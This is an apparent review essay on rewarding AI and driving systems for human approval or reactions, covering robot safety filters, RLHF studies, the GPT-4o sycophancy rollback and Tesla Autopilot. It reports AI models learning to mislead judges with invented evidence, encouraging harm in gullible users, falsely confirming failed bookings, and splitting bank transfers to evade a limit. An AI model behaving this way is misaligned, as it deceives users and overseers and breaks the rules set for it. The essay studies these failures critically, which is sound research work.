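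Both experiments used recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment, so nobody reacted to the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues fed the recordings to the learning algorithm in sequence, but they don't explain how they matched a recorded error response to a mistake by the arm. The experiments therefore don't show that people watching this arm would notice its dangerous movements.

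### A safety filter adjusted by ratings

At KTH in Stockholm, Marta and colleagues used ratings of perceived safety to adjust a "shield", a filter they built to limit what a robot may do. One training loop teaches the robot its task within the limit. A second loop shows people sample runs and adjusts the limit according to their feedback. For a robot that moves among people, the limit is the minimum distance it must keep from them. Lecture slides by one of the researchers, *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback* (Pek, 2022), describe the details.

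People rate the runs on a scale from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe". The method converts each rating into a guess about where the limit should be. A rating of "fine" supports the current estimate, and more extreme ratings point to values further away. If the limit starts at $\mu_0$ with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and $n$ guesses have the mean $\bar{x}$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the new limit is

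$$\mu = \frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + n\bar{x}/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n/\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the robot starts with a minimum distance of 1 metre, and ten guesses average 1.4 metres. If both standard deviations are 0.5 metres, the new minimum is 1.36 metres. The robot then trains with this minimum, and the process repeats until the estimate hardly changes.

Marta and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated moon lander, where the filter limited the use of the main engine and a program replaced the human raters. The limit settled at the right value even when half of the ratings were random, though it took longer. They also ran two user studies with the mobile robot, and report that the method converged on policies that people perceived as safe.

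This design leaves less room for reward hacking than rewarding the robot for people's reactions. The robot gets no reward for looking safe, because people's ratings affect only the limit. It also isn't trained to be ever more reassuring, since the target is "fine" and ratings of "very safe" loosen the limit. Distance is also a good choice of limit, because keeping further away usually makes people safer as well as calmer.

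The filter still depends on the accuracy of people's impressions. If a friendlier-looking robot led people to rate its runs "very safe", the method would let it come closer, even if it was just as likely to hit someone. People would also have trouble accounting for a fault in the robot's distance sensor, because they could not see it.

### Faces, skin and the movement of the car

The choice of signal matters as much as how training uses it. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) compared several signals with what passengers reported. In a moving simulator, 32 people took a calm and a more dynamic automated ride. Each ride included a stop at a sign, with or without a pedestrian crossing. Participants continuously reported how comfortable they felt by turning a knob.

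The facial analysis covered the most uncomfortable condition, the dynamic ride with the pedestrian. Of the 24 people whose faces the software could analyse reliably, 15 looked neutral throughout. Eight of the other nine looked happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. The software detected fear less than any other emotion. It is known to mistake fear for sadness or surprise, but the researchers checked the videos and found no obvious reactions that it had missed. Participants did not look frightened, perhaps because they knew they were in a simulator, but they reported clear discomfort using the knob.

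The smiles probably showed relief, so a car rewarded for making passengers smile could learn to frighten them and then stop in time.

Skin conductance was more informative but added little to predictions based on the car's movements. A neural network that predicted comfort from the car's acceleration was off by an average of 1.33 points on the ten-point scale. With skin conductance alone, the error was 1.66, and with both it was 1.35. But with both, 65.1% of predictions fell within one to two points of the person's rating, slightly more than the 62.9% for acceleration alone. All participants experienced the same recorded movements, so the training and test data contained nearly identical stretches. The network may do much worse on an unfamiliar ride.

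In the dynamic ride, passengers lost twice as much comfort when a pedestrian was crossing, although the car braked in exactly the same way. In the calm ride, the pedestrian made no significant difference. New Zealand drivers had given little weight to how badly a roadside pole could hurt them, but people apparently do consider severity when they can see the possible victim.

A network given only the car's acceleration cannot detect this difference. Van Elburg and colleagues tried adding the time until the car would hit the pedestrian, but predictions on the test data got worse, which they attribute to overfitting. They left this input out of the final version. If an engineer used that version as a reward, the car could learn about the pedestrian only through skin conductance, which hardly influenced the predictions.

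### How experience changes the body's response

Bodily signals also differ from person to person. Kinnear (2009), in *Driving as You Feel*, showed 12 films of ordinary driving to 11 learners, 21 drivers who had held a licence for less than three years and 18 drivers with more experience. Each film contained one major hazard, such as a pedestrian running into the road to catch a bus. Participants used a slider to rate how hazardous the situation seemed, while electrodes measured their skin conductance.

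As a hazard developed, the experienced drivers' skin responded in 65% of the films on average, compared with 32% for the less experienced drivers and 24% for the learners. Differences in age did not explain the gap. Yet the three groups gave similar slider ratings, and people's ratings were not significantly related to how often their skin responded.

Among the less experienced drivers, those who had driven under 1,000 miles in the past year responded in 22% of the films, and those who had driven more responded in 52%. The second group had only six people, but the trend suggests that the body learns to anticipate hazards through practice. This is a good reason to record experienced drivers, as the pulse study did. It also suggests that bodily signals can contain information that ratings lack.

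Kinnear's film experiment doesn't show that skin conductance can be used to distinguish danger from safety. Every film contained a hazard, and Kinnear analysed only the period around it, so the experiment didn't measure how often experienced drivers respond when nothing is wrong. An earlier experiment with still pictures included safe scenes. Experienced drivers responded to 34% of the pictures of developing hazards and 28% of the safe ones, while less experienced drivers responded to 14% and 21% respectively. Experienced drivers may simply respond more often to everything, although still pictures are a poor substitute for driving and produced few responses.

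If drivers learn these responses from experience, the responses will be most reliable for dangers they have noticed. Someone who has often safely driven past a danger without noticing it has had no chance to learn to fear it. People who reported more serious near misses responded to developing hazards more often (r = 0.35), though this correlation doesn't prove that the near misses taught them to do so.

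### Rare crashes and hidden hazards

The mazes and roads in the driving experiments contained hazards that people could see, and the cars crashed often enough in training to learn from the crashes. A collision penalty helps much less when crashes are rare. In the earlier comparison of two driving styles, the safer style scored higher only if the penalty for a crash was more than 556 times the penalty for an uneasy trip. Zhuang and colleagues deduct 100 points for a crash. Even if they deducted only one point for an uneasy trip, the style that crashes ten times as often would still score higher.

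Hidden hazards cause a different problem. Suppose parts of the maze are icy but look like ordinary floor. Drivers who don't know about the ice stay calm as they approach it, so a network trained on their pulse predicts calm there. A car penalized for collisions can learn to slow down in the icy parts after a few crashes. If its only reward is predicted calm, and collisions don't end the run, nothing in its training teaches it to slow down there.

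Longer training could also lead a car to exploit gaps in what the pulse network had learned. This network, which supplied the reward, was trained on one person's drive of about 20 minutes, and the car can get into situations during its own training that this person never encountered. For example, a car with a forward-facing camera might learn to turn alongside a wall so that the wall leaves the camera's view, which could raise the predicted calm even as the car scrapes along the wall. This would be the same kind of failure as the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the object.

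McDuff and Kapoor did not report any such behaviour, but their design made it unlikely to increase the agent's reward, because scraping the wall would have ended the run. To test a reaction reward on its own, researchers would have to remove both the collision penalty and the automatic end of the run. They would also need to include hazards that the human drivers could not sense, and keep counting collisions as the predicted calm rises.

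## Training experiments with human approval of language models

Researchers can more easily run the test that the driving experiments lacked on language models. They can give a model questions with known answers, reward it only for seeming right, and count its errors as approval rises. A wrong answer that a judge accepts corresponds to a hazard that a passenger overlooks, although few wrong answers in these experiments could hurt anyone.

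The approval may come from paid annotators, who compare or grade answers to other people's questions, or from end users, who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to answers to their own questions. The two groups have different weaknesses, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward depends on whether an output is correct. The human reward depends on whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct. The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward, usually a reward model. The researchers increased the training reward and measured whether correctness and human approval increased with it.

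In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, another model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

For reading, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained a task-specific one on people's verdicts about arguments of this kind, and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and pick the better of two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, judges had checked programs mainly by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with the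 judges almost as well as the judges agreed with one another (r = 0.59 and 0.63).

The final judges were 35 experienced readers, who could consult the story and had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience, who could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it. They earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

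| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. But the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 percentage points on programs.

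Before training, judges on the reading task were wrong 41–43% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. This was probably because hardly anyone can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. Training the model with the task-specific reward raised the judges' error rate above 50%.

Actual risk depends most on how many outputs are both wrong and accepted. Judges err either by accepting a wrong output, which raises approval, or by rejecting a correct one, which lowers it. If correctness stays the same, the number of accepted wrong outputs therefore rises by half the combined increase in approval and judges' errors. That comes to about 11 more accepted wrong outputs per 100 outputs with the task-specific reward, 8 with the general reward and 14 in programming.

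Before training, the reading model often backed a wrong answer with irrelevant quotations, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented evidence that fitted its answer. The programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after training, so judges relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

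Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result. To check whether the training reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models on the true reward. This increased correctness and raised the false positive rate much less.

Other researchers treated the study as strong evidence about RLHF in general. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how rewards shape language models, cites the result for the general reward as a compelling example of training that makes a model more persuasive instead of better. In that result, approval rose 9.4 points and correctness fell 1.8 points.

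### Stories cut short

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in the code for the reading task. During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions, it classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the story.

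The trained model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, but training could still make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Readers of the original paper could hardly have known that the reward model did not receive the story. A table in an appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model that had to answer the questions.

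Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward rose, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%.

In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their results don't support this. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but removed the text again. Accuracy barely rose above chance, but they no longer saw it fall as the reward increased, so the newer model or the reasoning step must have made some difference. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow because it requires accuracy to fall. It excludes a model that becomes more convincing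 while its accuracy stays the same, which is essentially what Wen and colleagues had reported.

The original team defended its design in a reply in the forum version of the reanalysis, first posted in December 2025. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text. They also pointed out that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

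The comparison with hurried judges is only partly convincing, because the judges in the final evaluation could look things up in the story. Shortening the text for the answering model is harder to defend, because a developer who wants correct answers about a document would give the model the whole document.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so its verdicts still stand. Those verdicts show that training with a reward computed without access to the facts can produce arguments that fool people who have that access. This is an extreme case of partial observability, consistent with the theorem by Lang and colleagues. But the reading task is no longer good evidence that RLHF produces such arguments when the reward model can check the facts.

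Nobody has measured the false positive rate in the corrected experiment, so the remaining wrong answers may still have become more convincing. Even if they did, people could accept fewer wrong answers overall because accuracy improved. If the false positive rate again rose from 46.7% to 70.2% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers accepted would fall from about 24 in every 100 answers to about 20.

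The programming result has held up better. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The model trained on the true reward presumably had the same limits, and it misled judges much less. But the evidence comes from only ten students, and the average increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049). The training reward also simulated how people check programs instead of using anyone's actual reactions.

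*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a separate experiment with a similar pattern. RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's answers that received the evaluators' top rating, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's three benchmarks, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The figures for misleading language don't measure how many people it misled.

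### Learning which users to mislead

Users' clicks are an attractive reward because they cost developers nothing and reflect what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on such feedback might do. Other language models played the users and rated the replies of a small chatbot based on Llama 3. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

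The experiments used four kinds of conversation in which users might reward harmful responses. Some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal. Others were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. A third group asked political questions, and a fourth wanted to book a ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool returned an error.

The chatbot had already had safety training and at first gave few harmful replies. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and violence and agreeing with even the most extreme political views. It also told users that their tickets were booked when the booking tool had failed. Users, like the robot hand's evaluators, couldn't see the failure, so they rated a false confirmation higher than an honest error message.

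Because it is implausible that every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, the researchers tried making only 2% of users in the conversations about personal problems receptive to harmful encouragement. The others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot received background on each user, which hinted that the receptive ones were gullible or dependent on it. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to treat the others properly. The hints about gullibility were not necessary, as other differences in background led to the same result.

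Simple arithmetic shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains $g$ points with a receptive user and loses $l$ points with anyone else. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, harmful replies raise the average reward only if

$$0.02\,g > 0.98\,l$$

so the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. If it can tell them apart, the other 98% no longer matter, and a harmful reply to a receptive user pays whenever $g$ is positive. The amplification formula that Shapira and colleagues derived then applies to each group separately.

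Paid annotators are harder to exploit than end users because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade its answer. It can therefore learn only tactics that work on annotators on average. Williams and colleagues note that annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because they reveal something about their views. Visitors to Chatbot Arena fall between the two groups because they rate answers to their own questions.

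Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harm. When only 2% of users were receptive, the chatbot scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users would eventually discover a missing ticket, but they might never realise that the chatbot had steered them away from buying one.

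The study used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward harmful replies. In the conversations about risky decisions, users who took the risk had a good experience, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but it doesn't measure how common the feedback is. The paper also cites Wen and colleagues as evidence of similar effects with real people, but that work now provides weaker support.

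Micah Carroll, who co-led the user feedback study, is also an author of the reanalysis, so the criticism comes from someone who takes the danger seriously. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, the best-known case being the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. They doubt only that we can learn much from the experiment about training on annotators' judgements.

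Real users seem to reward some bad advice. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's point of view. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots even when they gave bad advice. Advice from such a chatbot also made people more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. These findings are evidence about the preferences that a thumbs-up might record, but they don't show what training on those preferences would do.

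### Training chatbots to sound warm

Because of the affect heuristic, training a chatbot on people's reactions would probably make it friendlier. Several researchers have tested whether such training also changes its accuracy.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, rather than rewarding the models based on people's reactions. They tested the models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

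The original models answered 4–35% of the questions wrongly, depending on the task. After warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increase also depended on what else the user wrote.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
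| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 points higher, well above most of these averages. The pattern is still worrying because people often turn to a warm chatbot when they are sad.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested other explanations. Most of the warm models did as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Differences in reply length explained little of the gap. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and the error rates of these cold versions ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth itself caused the errors, although warm and cold replies may differ in other ways.

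Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They also trained control models on the same kind of conversations with the replies left unchanged. On many tests, these models lost at least as much accuracy as the warm ones. For example, Llama's score on common misconceptions fell by 9 points whether the replies were warm or unchanged. They conclude that most of the damage came from training on conversations that had little in common with the test questions.

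In their control experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of GPT-4o and two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues used only models with about 8 billion. Small models may lose more from any further training. Of the five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm, only the smallest did clearly worse on general knowledge afterward.

The newer study also provides little evidence about sycophancy. On its sycophancy test, all three models already sided with the user about 94–96% of the time before further training, so warmth could hardly raise that rate.

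One result from Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth can do harm. They also built a smaller training set that resembled the test questions. They wrote one version of the answers in a warm tone throughout and another in a tone that suited the subject, such as direct for mathematics and professional for medicine. They then tested whether the models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure.

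| Model | Honesty before training | After warm training | After training with a suitable tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

For all three models, the warm version was the least honest. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. With the larger training set, however, the warm models were more honest than those trained on unchanged replies, so the effect of warmth on honesty evidently varies.

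Emotional messages can also affect a model that has had no warmth training. When Shi and colleagues added expressions of emotion to difficult medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering. The warm Llama's accuracy fell by only about 4 points. Referring someone to crisis support doesn't help if they need the medical answer, though a judge may see it as the safe choice.

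One preliminary experiment in the warmth research rewarded a model mainly for empathy. It came closest to testing a reaction reward, because the algorithm could find on its own which kinds of answers scored well. The model's answers became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts and was less honest about its beliefs. The experiment was a single training run on one small model.

### Safe answers and unsafe actions

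Annotators who rate conversations judge what a model writes, but a model that can also make payments or change files may act in ways that don't match what it writes.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models the same instructions with and without tools. The models worked for a simulated bank that prohibited transferring more than $1,000 or splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. They could make transfers when they had tools and could only reply in words when they didn't. In one test, the researchers asked for a transfer of $2,000, which they described as an internal correction. The model refused and cited the limit when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had them.

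Llama 3.1 never broke the rules when responding only in text, but with tools it broke them or tried to in 63% of ordinary requests, 85% of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, and 82% of requests that required some arithmetic first. Mistral 7B had no violations on ordinary requests, but it had violations on 76% of requests presented as internal adjustments.

According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but the results section shows that Mistral's advice without tools broke the rules in 18% of the emergencies and 18% of the arithmetic problems. In emergencies, the rate was the same with tools.

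The researchers also compared a bank system that blocked prohibited transfers with one that let them through. In their example, the model's first transfer was $2,000 in the blocking system and $1,000 in the other. This difference is hard to explain, because the instructions were identical and the model's settings allowed no randomness, so the first transfer should have been the same. Some undocumented difference between the two systems may have affected the results.

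The experiment covers one simulated task and two older open models, and it can't show whether approval-based training caused the gap between what the models said and what they did. But it does show that a refusal in conversation is poor evidence of what a model will do when it can act, even though an annotator who read only the refusal would have rated the model as safe.

Developers' own tests can also miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, so the case is evidence about the limits of testing but not about human approval as a reward.

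Asking an agent to reconsider is not a reliable safeguard either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that RLHF trains models to treat a person's question about an answer as a sign that the answer was wrong. An agent may abandon a correct decision because its supervisor asked about it. The supervisor can't tell this from the correction of a real mistake, and may feel reassured in both cases.

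## Deployed systems: chatbots, driver assistance and robotaxis

In the experiments with simulated users, a chatbot rewarded for good ratings learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on ratings from real users. It withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

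OpenAI first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and gives most of the detail.

The reward for such updates combines many signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

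Individually harmless changes to a reward can add up to a harmful one. Suppose user ratings have a weight of $w$ in the reward and everything else has a weight of $1 - w$. If an agreeable but unsound answer gets two more points than a sound one on user ratings and one less on everything else, it scores higher overall when $2w > 1 - w$, or $w > 1/3$. Raising $w$ from 0.25 to 0.30 still leaves the sound answer with the higher score, but a second increase of 0.05 gives the unsound answer the higher score. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

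Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested the model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions.

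The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward used the same kind of signal, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well on that measure.

Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article about the episode, gives an example in which the model affirmed a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

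The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

This is the best-documented case of a reaction reward going wrong in a product, but the evidence about the cause is limited. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. Its two accounts differ slightly. In the first, OpenAI says it already used thumbs-up ratings to shape its models, while in the second it describes a signal that was new in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI used the ratings differently in earlier models, but then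 outsiders can't tell how much changed in April. The evidence that approval-based testing missed the problem is much stronger, because OpenAI describes its own decision and calls it wrong.

Many users noticed the flattery and complained about it publicly, but the ratings apparently didn't reflect the problem. One likely reason is that a thumbs-up applies to a single answer, and users who enjoy one compliment become suspicious when every idea gets one.

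OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover that the advice was bad, but it won't help when they keep believing a false reassurance, because they may stay satisfied for a long time.

### A man who stopped taking his medication

Restoring the old version did not end harmful reassurance. In June 2025, the New York Times published an article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions, and the article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. One of these people, a Manhattan accountant, had started asking the chatbot in May whether reality is a simulation. According to the article, ChatGPT encouraged the idea, told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, and advised him to minimize contact with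 other people.

The cause is disputed. The man and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that could explain a break with reality. OpenAI said it was trying to reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce "existing" negative behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour came first. Nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. There is no evidence that training on user ratings produced these replies. If the dates are right, OpenAI had withdrawn the April update before ChatGPT wrote them, so that update can't have produced them.

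Someone in the middle of such a conversation is a poor judge of it. For weeks, the man would probably have given good ratings to the same replies that were persuading him to give up the people and the medication that might have protected him.

### Autopilot and drivers who stopped watching

A driver assistance system can cause a similar loss of caution even if nobody has trained it on approval. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when necessary.

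The US regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside about half of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal.

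NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the crashes where investigators could reconstruct the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. In one fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit a lorry that was turning across its path in plain view.

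These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. The car measured attention by small forces on the steering wheel, which a driver can supply without looking at the road. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot "invited greater driver confidence" because it was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, while its checks on the driver were weak. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings, and NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the improvements worked.

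The name "Autopilot" may have added to drivers' confidence. NHTSA notes that it suggests the driver isn't in control, while other manufacturers use words such as "assist". The car also resisted small steering corrections and switched off its lane-keeping when the driver made one, which would teach most people to leave the wheel alone.

NHTSA did not show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. The investigators studied only crashes, not cases where drivers saw the hazard and braked in time, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how often drivers stop paying attention. The crash rate is also unknown, because Tesla's cars usually report a crash automatically only if an airbag or a similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record.

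### How attention changes over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has produced some evidence on drivers' attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. When the car detected too little force on the steering wheel, it flashed a visual reminder. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and finally it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

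Over the month, first reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they had before a reminder escalated. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel around an ordinary reminder rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from the road rose by 9 points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

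This resembles reward hacking with the roles reversed. The car measured attention by movements of the wheel, and people learned to move the wheel without being attentive, some by nudging it with a knee. The measure also produced false alarms, since the driver already had a hand on the wheel in about half of the ordinary reminders.

Mueller and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that people adapt to whatever rules a car enforces, so stricter rules could make them drive more safely. The fall in escalated reminders supports this. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so little can be inferred from those numbers about drivers in general. The researchers also analysed only the periods around reminders, which may differ from the rest of the drive.

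Other cars have the same problem. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study of Volvo's Pilot Assist. Drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using it than while driving unassisted. Some did this from the start, while others did it more as they got used to the system.

*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of regular users of three systems. 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with only 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. None of the three systems makes a car self-driving. The systems' designs could explain the difference, but each brand also attracts different buyers.

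### No clear benefit in the crash data

IIHS (2024) studied BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years and found little sign that partial automation prevented crashes, so it may not make up for the risk of making drivers too comfortable. Automatic emergency braking clearly helped. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than Rogues without any crash avoidance features. Insurance claims did not fall significantly further when a car also had partial automation.

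Police records at first suggested otherwise, because Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes. *Convenience or safety system?*, the paper behind this comparison, checks whether ProPILOT caused the extra reduction by comparing types of road. If it did, the benefit should be largest on motorways, where people use it most. But compared with Rogues that had only emergency braking, those with ProPILOT had 26% fewer front-to-rear crashes on motorways and similar roads and 43% fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom switch it on. Something else about these cars or their owners must have helped. Headlights may be part of the explanation, since Rogues with ProPILOT usually had better ones and their advantage in avoiding lane departures was greatest in the dark.

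The study's data didn't show whether the system was on when a crash happened, and newer systems may do better. But for the cars studied, the crash records showed no safety benefit to support people's confidence in partial automation.

### What made Full Self-Driving users feel safe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles city streets and junctions, though the driver must still supervise it. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 people testing an early version. They searched the transcripts for passages where someone mentioned both a manoeuvre and a feeling about safety, and noted whether the car had done what the person wanted.

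All 37 mentions of feeling unsafe came from situations in which the car had not done what the driver wanted, such as when it merged without matching the speed of traffic. That is encouraging for training on drivers' reactions. But drivers also described 13 situations in which the car had not done what they wanted and they still felt safe. These made up about a quarter of the unmet expectations that drivers mentioned along with feeling safe or unsafe.

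They gave two main reasons for feeling safe. Some said they could easily take over. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked for no reason. Another, who said they had never felt unsafe, braked when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Others trusted the car's decisions over their own because so many that seemed odd had turned out well.

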